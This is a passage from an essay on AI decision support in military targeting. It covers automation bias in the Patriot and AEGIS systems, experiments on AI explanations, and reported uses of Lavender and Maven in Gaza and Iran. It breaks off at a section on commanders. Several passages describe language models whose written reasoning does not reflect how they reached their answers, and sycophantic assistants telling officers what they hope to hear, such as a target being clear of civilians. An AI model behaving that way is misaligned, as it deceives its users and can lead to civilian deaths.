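The Army's first correction after the Tornado shootdown was to keep launchers on standby. This added a step to the process but gave no one better information about the target, and it did not prevent the F-18 shootdown.

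Major General Michael Vane, then the Army's chief of air defence artillery, later asked how crews could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." According to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*, he also worried about crews' "unwarranted trust in automation". At his request, the Army Research Laboratory began an investigation in 2004. Hawley, who worked on it, concluded that the Army had trusted the system naively and had not prepared its crews to supervise it. He thought supervising an automatic system was a different job from operating one by hand and needed different preparation. In 2017 he wrote that the Army had still not fully grasped how poorly Patriot's automatic mode suited the environment in which it operated.

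### How the Navy used a similar system

The US Navy's AEGIS system tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and can fire automatically. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita argue that the Navy organised its crews to favour human decisions. Several qualified sailors work to identify a single radar track, and they can do so by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warns that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft may be faulty.

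A crew that doubts its equipment may be no slower to fire. The same manual says that if time is short and an aircraft does not send the correct reply, the crew must assume it is an enemy.

In 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes, which used the AEGIS combat system, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing nearly 300 people. AEGIS correctly showed a civilian aircraft climbing after take-off, but the crew reported a military aircraft descending towards them. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, the year before.

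Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin say the crew rejected a correct output, which would make this a case of algorithm aversion. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita say more cautiously that the crew did not seem to recognise the information. If the crew distrusted AEGIS, evidence of its reliability might have helped prevent the error. If they misread the screen because they expected an attack, they needed a clearer display or someone whose job was to question their reading of it.

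The comparison between the two services is only suggestive, because the shootdowns took place 15 years apart and in different circumstances. The Navy manual also dates from after the Vincennes disaster, so it may not reflect what that crew had learned. Still, crews made fatal mistakes both when they trusted a wrong output and when they failed to use a correct one. Telling staff to be more sceptical would address only the first problem.

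The Navy's approach also takes a lot of people, while armies often adopt decision-support software so that they need fewer. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin report that about 20 people using the Maven Smart System, an American targeting tool, matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. An army could assign some of the freed staff to check the software's recommendations, but it would then reduce its staff by less.

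## Do explanations help people catch the machine's errors?

In several experiments, explanations made people more willing to accept a machine's advice, with little or no improvement in spotting when it was wrong. Explanations that made a mistake easy to see did help. An army with few people to check recommendations may therefore not be able to rely on explanations alone to help each of them catch more mistakes.

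### Kinds of explanation

An explanation may describe how the software reached its output or point the officer to evidence about whether the output is right, but few kinds of explanation do both well.

For pictures, software can display a heatmap, which colours the regions that most affected the score. If the tank classifier's heatmap highlights the snow around a vehicle, an engineer can see that the classifier is relying on the background. But a heatmap does not show how the program used those regions. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, presents two heatmaps for the same photograph of a dog. One marks the evidence for a Siberian husky and the other the evidence for a transverse flute, and they look almost the same. Rudin adds that researchers often publish only the heatmap for the correct label, which hides this problem. An officer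 might therefore want to see the heatmap for "tractor" as well as the one for "tank".

Software that works on records can instead list the factors behind its output and give each a weight. For a man on a target list, the factor with the most weight might be that his phone was near a weapons store. If the program only adds up a few weighted factors, the list shows its whole calculation. An opaque program needs a second program to estimate the weights, and those estimates may be wrong. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025) warn in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* that such an explanation may name a factor the system never used. One popular method can also produce different sets of "important" factors when run twice on the same case.

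Rudin argues that these second programs must sometimes be wrong, because a perfectly accurate one would be equivalent to the original and could replace it. Even when their outputs match the original's, their explanations can be false. Suppose a program uses people's age and criminal record to predict whether they will be arrested again. Since both are correlated with race in the American data, an explanation program could reproduce most of the predictions with a rule based on race, which the original did not use. Similarly, an officer might read that software flagged a man because of the district he lives in, when it had used his phone calls.

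Rudin proposes using models that people can follow in the first place. She says they often predict about as well as opaque ones when the data consists of meaningful records. For example, a model with three rules about age and past crimes was as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial tool used in American courts that needs more than 130 inputs. If the same were true of phone and location records, an army could nominate people as targets without an opaque model. Such models are harder to make for recognising vehicles in pictures, though she thinks designers can build in some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy.

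A *counterfactual* explanation describes a change that would have reversed the output, such as "the software would not have flagged him if his phone had been elsewhere on Tuesday". Anyone with access to the software can verify this by changing the input and rerunning it. But many changes might reverse the same output, and Martens and colleagues point out that someone could show only the convenient ones.

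Software can also display similar past cases. If the training pictures most like the new one all show tractors, the officer has good reason to doubt the label "tank". But these pictures show how the classifier reached its label only if it works by comparing new pictures with them. Otherwise a separate program has chosen them, and it may measure similarity differently from the classifier.

A confidence score comes from the system itself but gives no reasons. It is most useful if it is calibrated, meaning that about 85% of outputs scored 0.85 are right. Bansal and colleagues (*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, 2020) had to adjust their classifier's scores because they were poorly calibrated, which is common with neural networks. An army could do the same, but scores adjusted on summer pictures may be wrong in winter.

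The officer can also check a recommendation against the source evidence, such as the drone footage or the intercepted call. This is often the best check, even though it doesn't show how the software works, because the officer can see, for example, whether the vehicle has a gun.

Language models can write out reasons in ordinary sentences. These are the easiest explanations to read, but they raise problems of their own.

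### What happened when people saw explanations

Bansal and colleagues asked people to judge whether reviews of beer and books were positive or negative, and to answer questions from a law school admission test. The AI got 84% of the reviews and 65% of the test questions right, roughly the same as people working alone. Some participants saw only the AI's answer and confidence score. Others also saw an explanation, in the form of highlighted words for the reviews and a short written argument for the test questions. Each group had about 100 people.

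On the beer reviews, people working alone got 82% right. Those who saw the AI's answer and confidence score got 89% right, and those who also saw highlighted words got 88%. Explanations made no significant difference to accuracy in the other tasks either, even when a person had written them.

Explanations did not have the same effect in every case included in the averages. They made people more accurate when the AI was right. When it was wrong, they made people less accurate on the beer reviews and test questions but more accurate on the book reviews, possibly because most of the AI's mistakes there were easy to spot, so participants learned to be wary. Of the participants whose comments the researchers analysed, 17 said they had used the explanations to check the AI's reasoning, while 29 had used them to skim the text faster. Targeting staff with too many nominations to review might also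 be tempted to use explanations to skim.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca and colleagues, 2021) tested ways to make people think before they accept advice. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI that recognised the right ingredient 75% of the time gave them suggestions with explanations. Some participants saw the suggestion and explanation immediately, while others used designs meant to make them think for themselves, such as a wait before the suggestion appeared. The analysis covered 199 people.

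When the AI was wrong, people who were immediately shown its suggestion with an explanation found the right ingredient only 8% of the time. The figure rose to 27% with the designs that encouraged thinking, but people with no AI found the right ingredient 49% of the time. The comparison did not include people who saw advice without an explanation, so it cannot show how much of the harm came from the explanation and how much from the advice itself.

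Participants tended to do worse when the AI was wrong if they said they trusted it and would like to use it often. An army that picks the display its operators prefer might therefore pick a worse one.

### A trial with used cars

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) shows the separate effect of explanations more clearly. In its trial, 240 people with experience of buying or evaluating used cars each judged whether the prices of 16 cars were reasonable, with help from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Only half saw written explanations. The researchers also varied whether people saw just the AI's overall verdict or also two separate verdicts, one based on the car's photographs and the other on its technical details.

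Explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. People rejected wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants with explanations made about three percentage points more correct decisions overall, but mainly because they agreed more often with an AI that was usually right. Even those who saw explanations and separate verdicts got only 66.9% of the cars right, when they would have got 75% by accepting all the AI's advice.

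In targeting, agreeing with the machine more often could be a bad way to improve accuracy, because accuracy gives equal weight to missing a tank and killing a farmer. If 100 of 1,000 nominations are wrong, reviewers who reject 40.0% of the wrong ones approve 60 of them, and reviewers who reject 37.7% approve about 62. These percentages come from car buyers, not targeting staff, but they show how explanations could improve overall accuracy without saving any civilians.

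Showing people the separate verdicts reduced their rejection of wrong advice from 41.9% to 35.8%, which in the same example would mean 64 wrong attacks instead of 58. People accepted the AI's advice more often when the two verdicts agreed, but hardly reacted when the verdicts disagreed. The researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right equally often in both cases, so agreement was not evidence that it was right. Ignoring disagreement therefore did no harm in this trial, but it might in a real system where disagreement was a sign of error.

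Military software that combines drone footage with phone data could have a similar effect. An officer may be reassured when both point to the same building, even if the two sources are not independent. There is some reason to expect that people would notice if the sources conflicted. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) cites earlier research in which people were more likely to question an AI when its visual and written explanations conflicted. When both explanations were wrong, they could doubly mislead people.

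Reviews of many experiments give little reason to think that explanations help on average. Mishra and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which AI advice improved people's performance but explanations added no further improvement. Haag (2026) conducted a newer meta-analysis with 4,589 participants, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, because some studies had reported improvements and others negligible or negative effects.

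None of the experiments on explanations described here tested military staff or used a targeting task, and the AI they used was again wrong far more often than an army would tolerate.

### Explanations that are easy to check

Explanations clearly helped people catch the machine's errors in a maze experiment reported in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022). The paper argues that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right, so an explanation will make them check more only if it makes checking much easier.

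In the first study, 340 people had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. The AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. For half the participants, it also highlighted a path to that exit. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall. The highlighted path made no clear difference in small and medium mazes, which people could solve fairly easily themselves. In the largest mazes, 50 squares on each side, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong suggestions.

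The form of the explanation mattered too. Other participants received the same path as a list of directions, such as "left, up, right", which they had to trace through the maze. They accepted wrong suggestions about as often as people with no explanation. In a small exploratory study, the display made mistakes more obvious by stopping the path at the wall or turning it blue beyond that point. People then accepted still fewer wrong suggestions.

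But a maze is an unusually favourable case. A path that reaches the exit without crossing a wall proves that the exit is right, and the explanation for a wrong answer always contains a visible error. Few explanations in targeting can prove an answer right in this way. A highlighted gun barrel is evidence that a vehicle is a tank, but the "barrel" may be a pipe on a trailer. If software flags a man because he visited a weapons store, the explanation can be true even if he was only there to deliver bread.

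Some parts of targeting are more like the maze. Software that recommends a munition could show the expected blast radius on a map, and an officer could quickly see whether it reaches a school. Software that reports that a vehicle has not moved since morning could show two timestamped pictures. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) also concludes that different decisions may need different kinds of support, so a general requirement to "explain" could easily produce the wrong kind.

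### Does an explanation create false confidence?

Wood warned that explanations could do harm in combat. A soldier who has seen a system perform well many times, always with an explanation, may start to treat the explanation as a justification and fail to notice when one is flawed. A fuller explanation might reveal the mistake, but soldiers in combat may have no time to read it.

He also worried that armies might treat explainability as a "check box" that makes a system acceptable, and then put less effort into training people with that particular machine. They might also assume that someone who can read one system's explanations can easily move to another.

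The experiments partly support Wood's warning about individuals. Explanations made people more willing to agree with the AI in the used-car trial, and worse at dealing with its mistakes in two of Bansal and colleagues' three tasks. But the used-car trial did not clearly show that people rejected wrong advice less often, and the maze experiments show that an explanation can make people more critical if it exposes the mistake. Wood's warning holds for explanations that only make an answer sound reasonable, but applies much less to those that let people test the answer.

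There is also evidence that explaining a system in advance can help. In two experiments reported in *Knowing (Not) to Know*, experts could make predictions in their own field or delegate them to an AI. Those who first received an explanation of the AI's overall logic became better at judging their own ability, so they delegated more often and more effectively. This fits quite well with Wood's view that soldiers should get to know a machine before they rely on it, because the experts received the explanation as preparation and did not have to interpret a new one for every case.

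These experiments studied individuals, not how organisations train them, so they do not test his prediction about armies, but it is plausible. A ministry that promises "appropriate understanding" could add heatmaps to a screen and report that its software is explainable, without checking whether officers reject more wrong targets. The Patriot crews' experience showed that an army can also cut back on training in judgement when it trusts a system too much.

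Even an accurate explanation can give an officer false confidence, because it usually covers only what the software considered and the officer also needs to know what it left out. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, notes that a system might reliably find enemy vehicles while taking no account of civilians nearby. Its explanation could show the officer exactly why it identified a vehicle as a tank without mentioning the family beside it. Rudin notes similarly that COMPAS does not consider how serious the current crime is. She suspects that many judges do not know this, although they are supposed to account for the seriousness of the crime themselves.

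### Reasons written by language models

A language model produces text piece by piece, each piece depending on the text before it. If an officer asks one whether a building is a command post and then asks why, it can write a convincing list of reasons. But nothing in this process guarantees that those reasons describe the calculation that produced the first answer. They may just be reasons people commonly give for such a conclusion.

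Some models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text can affect the answer, since the model uses it as input, but it may still omit something that mattered. Researchers can test for this by adding a hint to a question. If the hint changes the answer and the written reasoning never mentions it, the reasoning is not a faithful account. Models have failed such tests, including some that write long reasoning first. So an officer should not treat the written reasoning as a record of how the model reached its answer.

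People may find a model's explanations persuasive even when its answer is wrong. In the used-car trial, the language model GPT-5.1 wrote a short case for each of its verdicts, and participants who read these explanations still accepted more than 60% of its wrong verdicts.

It may be safer for the officer to use the model's answer as a guide to the sources. If the answer includes a claim that radio traffic came from the building, it can link to the intercepts for the officer to read. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who made more use of the underlying evidence reported relying less on the AI, while those who made more use of its explanations reported relying on it more. These are only correlations, and people who already distrust an AI may be more inclined to look at the evidence.

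### Assistants that agree with the commander

Language models also tend to agree with their users, which researchers call sycophancy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma and colleagues (2023) asked five AI assistants for feedback on arguments, poems and mathematical solutions, and found that feedback on the same text changed with the preferences users had stated. Those assistants are now old, but researchers still study the problem. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) cites a 2026 *Nature* paper by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, "Training Language Models to Be Warm Can Reduce Accuracy and Increase Sycophancy".

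Jonathan Kwik, who co-wrote *Algorithmic fog of war*, examines in "Digital yes-men" what it could mean for armies if AI assistants tell users what they want to hear. The Dutch army has been developing its own assistant, DefGPT. In an interview with van Turennout in *AI in the battlefield*, Kwik imagines an officer who hopes to hear that a military objective is clear of civilians. The assistant says it is, even though a family has just moved in to shelter from the bombing. Kwik suggests reducing the danger through technical changes, operator training and different operating procedures.

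A sycophantic assistant may make the officer's own mistake look independently confirmed. The tank classifier's mistakes are different, because it gives a picture the same score whatever the officer hopes to find. An explanation from the assistant would make the problem worse by giving the officer a written argument for something they already wanted to believe.

An assistant can be sycophantic without stating anything false. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) notes that researchers also use the term for failing to question how a user has framed a request. If an officer asks for the best time to strike a command post, an assistant might suggest a time without asking whether the building is still a command post. A colleague who had not heard the officer's view could ask the assistant what is known about the building and compare the answer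 with the one the officer received.

### When an explanation helps

An explanation is most likely to help an officer reject a wrong recommendation if it makes the mistake visible. For example, it might show a path that goes through a wall, or a heatmap that highlights the snow instead of the vehicle. A fluent argument for the recommendation usually doesn't reveal the mistake. Including evidence against the recommendation may help, but the results are mixed. When Bansal and colleagues showed people the case for both possible answers whenever the AI was unsure, they agreed with the AI less often but did not become significantly more accurate.

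Checking also has to take much less effort than redoing the task. An officer with ninety seconds for each target can look at a highlighted gun barrel, but probably can't trace a page of reasoning back to its sources. The officer also needs something to check the explanation against, such as live footage or enough experience to recognise a loader's arm. Mishra and colleagues cite research suggesting that whether people can verify a claim themselves predicts their reliance better than whether they receive an explanation.

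Looking at the evidence before seeing the recommendation probably helps the officer, although the meal experiment suggests that this would recover only part of the accuracy people lose when the AI is wrong. Whether the explanation has to be faithful depends on how the officer uses it. If a heatmap only directs attention to part of a picture, the officer can judge that part without knowing how the classifier used it. But an officer who trusts the label because the heatmap highlights a gun barrel needs to know that the barrel raised the classifier's score for that label.

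A nomination based on a man's phone records would often meet none of these conditions. The officer might see forty accurate, weighted factors and no sign that the man's brother had been carrying the phone.

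## What do the reported uses in Gaza and Iran show?

The use of AI decision support in targeting is best documented in Israel's war in Gaza and the 2026 war between the United States and Iran. Most of the detail comes from officials who spoke to journalists anonymously, and neither the Israeli nor the US military has published the records that would confirm or refute their accounts.

### Three systems in Gaza

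The reports describe three Israeli programs. Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) proposes buildings to attack, and Lavender proposes people. A third program, Where's Daddy?, tracks the people Lavender has marked and alerts the army when one of them returns home, often to his family. All three count as decision support, because a person still has to approve the strike.

The Israeli military acknowledged Gospel's existence in November 2023, when it wrote that it used the program to produce targets quickly and that a person also examined them. It is less clear how much that person's review adds. The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza* cites an earlier report in the Israeli magazine +972 that Gospel generates targets "almost automatically".

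Most public knowledge of Lavender comes from six Israeli intelligence officers who spoke to the journalist Yuval Abraham. Abraham (2024) reports in *Lavender*, published by +972 and Local Call, that the program scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It was trained on data about known members to find people who resembled them. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, suggests features that such a program could use, including frequent changes of phone or address.

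Nover reports in *Israel's lethal AI* that Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people and was wrong about 10% of the time. Abraham's sources said the error rate came from a manual check of several hundred names about two weeks into the war, after which the army gave officers general approval to use the lists. If the rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people on it were not militants. This estimate is rough because, according to the sources, the army kept changing the score needed to get on the list. Lowering that score would normally add names and increase the share of mistakes.

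### Twenty seconds for each name

One of Abraham's sources said he normally spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a bombing, mostly to check that the target was male. The armed groups have no women in their military wings, so a woman on the list had to be a mistake. The army did not require officers to check thoroughly why Lavender had chosen someone, or to look at the raw intelligence behind the choice.

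Checking that a target is male can't catch a man whom the software has wrongly marked. If 100 names are wrong and 20 of them belong to women, the officer removes those 20 and approves the other 80. At 20 seconds each, one officer could get through all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. The 20-second figure comes from one officer's account of his own work, so others may have taken longer.

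### What the Israeli military says

The Conversation reports that the Israeli military replied that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources. The military denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone was one. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. Nover notes that the military did not deny Lavender's existence.

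The two accounts are partly compatible. A database that combines phone records with other intelligence could also produce a score, and officers in a hurry could have skipped an examination that the directives required. But the accounts conflict over whether software classified people as militants. Abraham's is fairly credible because several insiders described to him in detail how they used Lavender, but outsiders can't check his account without the system's test results or a log of its use.

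### Would an explanation have exposed Lavender's mistakes?

If Abraham's sources are right, an explanation could have exposed some of Lavender's mistakes. The sources said it sometimes marked people who shared a name with a militant or used a phone that had once belonged to one. An officer who saw that the score depended mainly on a phone could have asked who was carrying it now. But finding out might have taken an hour, and an officer with 20 seconds would probably have read the link to a militant's phone as a good reason to strike.

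The raw intelligence existed, but the army did not require officers to read it. Even if nobody could follow Lavender's calculation, officers could have looked in that intelligence for evidence about the man the system had flagged. They knew so little partly because of how the army had organised the work.

Other deaths resulted from what the army had decided to allow. According to Fortune (2024), the army had previously limited such assassinations to senior operatives. Abraham's sources said it now also approved strikes on junior ones, often at home, and accepted the deaths of 15 or 20 civilians for each. From an accurate explanation, an officer might have learned that a man was a junior member of Hamas and had just come home. The officer would have found no error, and the strike would still have killed the man's family.

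The criteria used to train Lavender were also loose. One source who had worked with the data scientists said they trained it on a broad idea of a "Hamas operative" that included some civil defence workers. A program that learns from such examples will tend to mark other civil defence workers. An engineer could find this fault by looking at the training data, without explaining any particular score, and the source had noticed it. The army also knew about the 10% error rate before it approved the lists. It therefore had some of the knowledge that people hope to get from explainability when it went ahead.

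Where's Daddy? reportedly sent an alert when a targeted man came home, but hours could pass before the bombing. Sometimes he had left by then, and the strike killed only his family or neighbours. The time of the alert and a fresh check of who was in the house would have helped the crew more than an explanation of why the program had sent the alert.

### Maven and Claude in the war with Iran

In Iran, American forces used a different kind of system, Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines more than 150 sources of data and lets staff manage targets from first detection to attack. It also runs Claude, a language model from the AI company Anthropic. People familiar with the operations told Lyngaas that tools like Claude sifted through the data and flagged potential targets for commanders (*The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*). *There is no battlefield exception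 to human-centered AI* (Gupta, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that Maven also supplied coordinates and ranked targets by importance.

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command (Centcom), confirmed in March that his forces were using "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sift through data in seconds, according to Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* (2026). Outsiders know much less about which tool did what for any particular target.

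O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the United States and Israel hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war and 13,000 within a month. General Michael Kurilla, the previous commander of US Central Command (Centcom), has said that Centcom built its system to attack more than 1,000 targets a day and that the system could handle more.

According to an article in War on the Rocks, 1,000 strikes a day leave about 86 seconds for each decision. This figure is the number of seconds in a day divided by 1,000, so it would describe an officer's actual workload only if one person decided on every strike, around the clock. Ten teams working in parallel would have over 14 minutes per decision, and staff had chosen many of the first day's targets beforehand. But the preparation was also fast. Drawing up lists of proposed targets took staff hours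 in earlier wars, and Maven reduced much of that work to several minutes, according to people involved in the Pentagon's internal review of a strike on a school.

### The school in Minab

That strike took place on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war. Two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The most detailed account comes from a Bloomberg investigation, which the Los Angeles Times published as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

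The death toll is uncertain. Within days, Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva said that 150 students had died, but Stewart and Ali could not confirm this (*Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*). Iranian state media reported that at least 168 children had died. In April, the prosecutor in Minab counted 156 dead, including 120 students and 26 teachers (DeCamp, 2026, *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*). Bloomberg similarly reported more than 150 dead, at least 123 of them children. The state media's figure for children is higher than the prosecutor's total, so it may have included adults.

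The school stood on land that was once part of a compound of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images indicate that builders had separated it from the base with walls and new entrances by 2017. A 2018 image shows brightly painted walls and a football pitch. The school had its own website. But American targeting data still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

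At least one American analyst had noticed the changes by 2019 and recorded them, but in a system that was not connected to the main intelligence database used for targeting. The Pentagon had also cut most of its civilian-harm specialists, and none reviewed the site before the strike.

UN investigators concluded in September that there were reasonable grounds to regard the strike as a war crime. They said the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". The Pentagon declined to comment on their report, and the United States has not publicly accepted responsibility for the strike.

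### Did Maven nominate the school?

No public evidence proves that Maven identified the compound as a target. Gupta reports that a former senior defence official warned the Washington Post against assuming it did, because the compound had probably been on American target lists for years. If that is right, people had identified it as a target long before Maven had its present role.

The officials who later spoke to Bloomberg described a larger role for Maven. They said staff entered the site, still under its old classification, into Maven along with other potential targets, and that it eventually emerged as a recommended target for the first day. This suggests Maven may have helped move an existing entry up the list. Their account doesn't establish whether the software or a person made the recommendation, or whether Claude was involved.

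The officials also said some Centcom staff relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. It is not clear why they expected this. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in the intelligence, and that no evidence shows its software was at fault. Someone familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Palantir has since added a Maven function that rechecks intelligence and flags inconsistencies.

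Officials have made stronger claims both for and against AI's involvement in targeting. At the UN Security Council on 24 November, an Iranian diplomat accused the United States of using Maven and Claude to choose targets on the day of the strike, according to *The Silicon Valley kill chain* (2026) in the Iranian newspaper Tehran Times. He cited published reports and, as far as the newspaper's account shows, offered no new evidence about the school. The same month, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a member of the Armed Services Committee, said there was "no reason to believe" AI was involved in targeting in Iran at all, but that she needed to know for a fact, according to *US senator calls for stronger human oversight of military AI* from the Iranian news agency ABNA24. Her statement is hard to reconcile with Cooper's account of AI in the war, and suggests that even senators who oversee the military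 had not received a clear answer.

### An investigation without a published report

By early March, American investigators believed that US forces were probably responsible for the strike on the Iranian school. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth then announced a formal investigation led by a general from outside Centcom (Fox News, *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*, 2026). In July, The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cited a CNN report that the military had delayed a related intelligence review.

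Officials told Bloomberg in September that the main investigation had been almost complete for months. In October, Hegseth's advisers were telling staff the report would not come out before the midterm elections on 3 November, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Officially, the Pentagon said the investigation was still going on.

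Both houses of Congress have drafted provisions to obtain the report. The House version would require the Pentagon to submit it to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of its completion. That deadline might not help much if the Pentagon can keep describing the investigation as unfinished.

### "Humans make decisions"

The Pentagon says that people make the lethal decisions. Lyngaas reports that Hegseth told senators in the spring, "AI is not making lethal decisions." A Pentagon official added that the human operator and the chain of command are responsible for the lawful use of an AI tool. Cooper has also said that humans will always make the final decisions on what to shoot.

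Nothing in the reports on Minab contradicts this. Under US military doctrine, a target passes through intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders before a crew launches a missile. If that happened here, many people had a chance to stop the strike. Their involvement would mean that the system was not an autonomous weapon, but it would not show that anyone checked whether the building was still a military facility.

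The Pentagon official also said that a human operator "has always been in the loop", and cited the department's directive on autonomy in weapons. But the directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and does not specify which levels are appropriate.

The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission discussed this problem in *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a hearing in the US House of Representatives on 16 September. The five witnesses came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, two research organisations and a university. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that they warned human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions. Anna Mysyshyn, Amanda Klasing and Joe Chapa testified about the time available for review, the need for audits and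 the harm to civilians.

The witnesses were campaigners and scholars, so their testimony is better evidence of the general problem than of what happened in Minab. One of them, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, later told O'Connor that armies deploy these systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible. He thinks leaders have confused speed and scale with victory. Former officials told O'Connor that the systems largely did what their programmers intended, but that the people using them may have been unable to keep up.

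### Would an explanation have saved the school?

If Maven did recommend the school, an accurate explanation might have been that the database listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility and that Centcom wanted to hit the Guard's navy first. An officer would probably have found this convincing, because the mistake was in the old record and the reasoning would have been sound for a real naval facility.

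This kind of mistake is older than AI. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had misidentified the building, and the databases that should have revealed the mistake still listed the embassy at its former address.

An explanation could have exposed the error in Minab if it had included the source and date of the classification. A note that the site's entry relied on pictures from before 2017 would have given the officer a reason to ask for newer ones. Such a note is closer to traceability than to explainability, because it only requires a record of where the information came from. A person would still need to examine the new pictures carefully. International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* describes a later test in which language models often marked the school as a target even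 on recent images.

Explanations would also have been limited by the data Maven received. If the analyst's remarks from 2019 never reached it, no explanation of its output could have mentioned them. To learn of them, someone would have had to connect the two systems or ask the analysts directly.

A different kind of explanation, a clear account of Maven's limits given before the war, might have helped staff who wrongly expected it to flag old intelligence. It could have shown them that no person or system was checking the age of the data. But they would still have needed time to check it themselves, and the order for an overwhelming first day had left them less time to do so.

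Explanations may matter more for finding out afterwards what went wrong. An article in War on the Rocks cites a 2021 American drone strike in Kabul that killed ten civilians. Investigators reconstructed what the analysts had seen and assumed, so the military could learn from the mistake. The article warns that this becomes impossible if no one can trace how an AI system nominates targets.

In the Minab case, investigators seem to have found the main causes without having to explain a model, because they could trace an old classification through the process. Lavender would probably be harder to investigate, because engineers might not be able to tell what to correct from a log of its scores and the officers' approvals.

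## Who answers for an unlawful strike based on a recommendation nobody can explain?

Suppose decision-support software recommends a house as a target, identifying it as a weapons store with a score of 0.91. An officer spends three minutes on the recommendation and approves a strike, which kills a family of five. The house never held weapons. Investigators later find the score and the officer's approval, but engineers cannot work out why the score was so high, partly because nobody saved the data the software used that day. The officer, her commander, the company that made the software and the state might each have to answer for the deaths.

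### The officer who approved the strike

A strike can break the law of war without anyone committing a crime. The officer had a duty to do everything feasible to verify that the house was a military objective. If she could have looked at drone footage and didn't, she probably broke that duty. But the Statute of the International Criminal Court does not list failure to verify as a war crime. To convict her of attacking civilians, prosecutors would have to prove that she meant to attack civilians.

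Coco writes mainly about autonomous weapons, but in one of his scenarios an operator approves a drone's request to fire, which is close to approving a nomination. The target turns out to be a civilian car. Coco concludes that an operator who trusted the machine would usually lack the required intent, because he did not know that the people in the car were civilians. The same reasoning would protect an officer who believed that the house was a weapons store.

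Under the Court's Statute, her honest mistake about the facts would rule out knowledge and intent, even if it was careless and unreasonable. Judges may treat a very unreasonable belief as a sign that she is lying, but they must acquit her if they accept that she was sincere. Automation bias makes sincere mistakes more likely, so it makes convictions less likely.

The result would be similar if the house did contain weapons and the software had failed to detect the family. Launching an attack that will cause clearly excessive civilian harm is a war crime, but under the Court's rules the attacker must have personally judged the harm excessive. An officer who believed the software's estimate of no civilians would not have made that judgement.

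Some lawyers want courts to read the rules more broadly. Coco discusses a proposal to treat wilful blindness as knowledge. It would apply if the officer strongly suspected that the house was an ordinary home and avoided opening the footage so she could deny knowing. The Court has not adopted this reading, and Coco notes that prosecutors might still be unable to prove intent.

The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia required only recklessness, which means foreseeing that something may happen and accepting the possibility. An officer with no reason to doubt the software would still escape conviction. Her case would be weaker if she knew that a tenth of its nominations were wrong, although every intelligence source is sometimes wrong. Judges would probably ask whether she had reason to doubt this particular nomination and what she could have done about it.

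National legislators can go further and punish negligence, which requires no awareness of the risk. The Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal laws, defines it as a gross deviation from the care a reasonable person would take in the same situation. Spending three minutes reviewing a house nominated as a target might be a gross deviation if the officer had all day, but not if the army sent her twenty nominations an hour.

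An explanation on her screen would change what prosecutors could prove. If she had read that the score depended on a phone whose owner had moved out a year earlier, she could hardly claim that she saw no risk. An opaque score gives her a better excuse, so an army that tells its officers less also makes them harder to prosecute. A record of what she did could help the defence by showing that she watched the footage and saw men carrying crates, or help the prosecution by showing that she approved the strike without opening anything.

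### The commander

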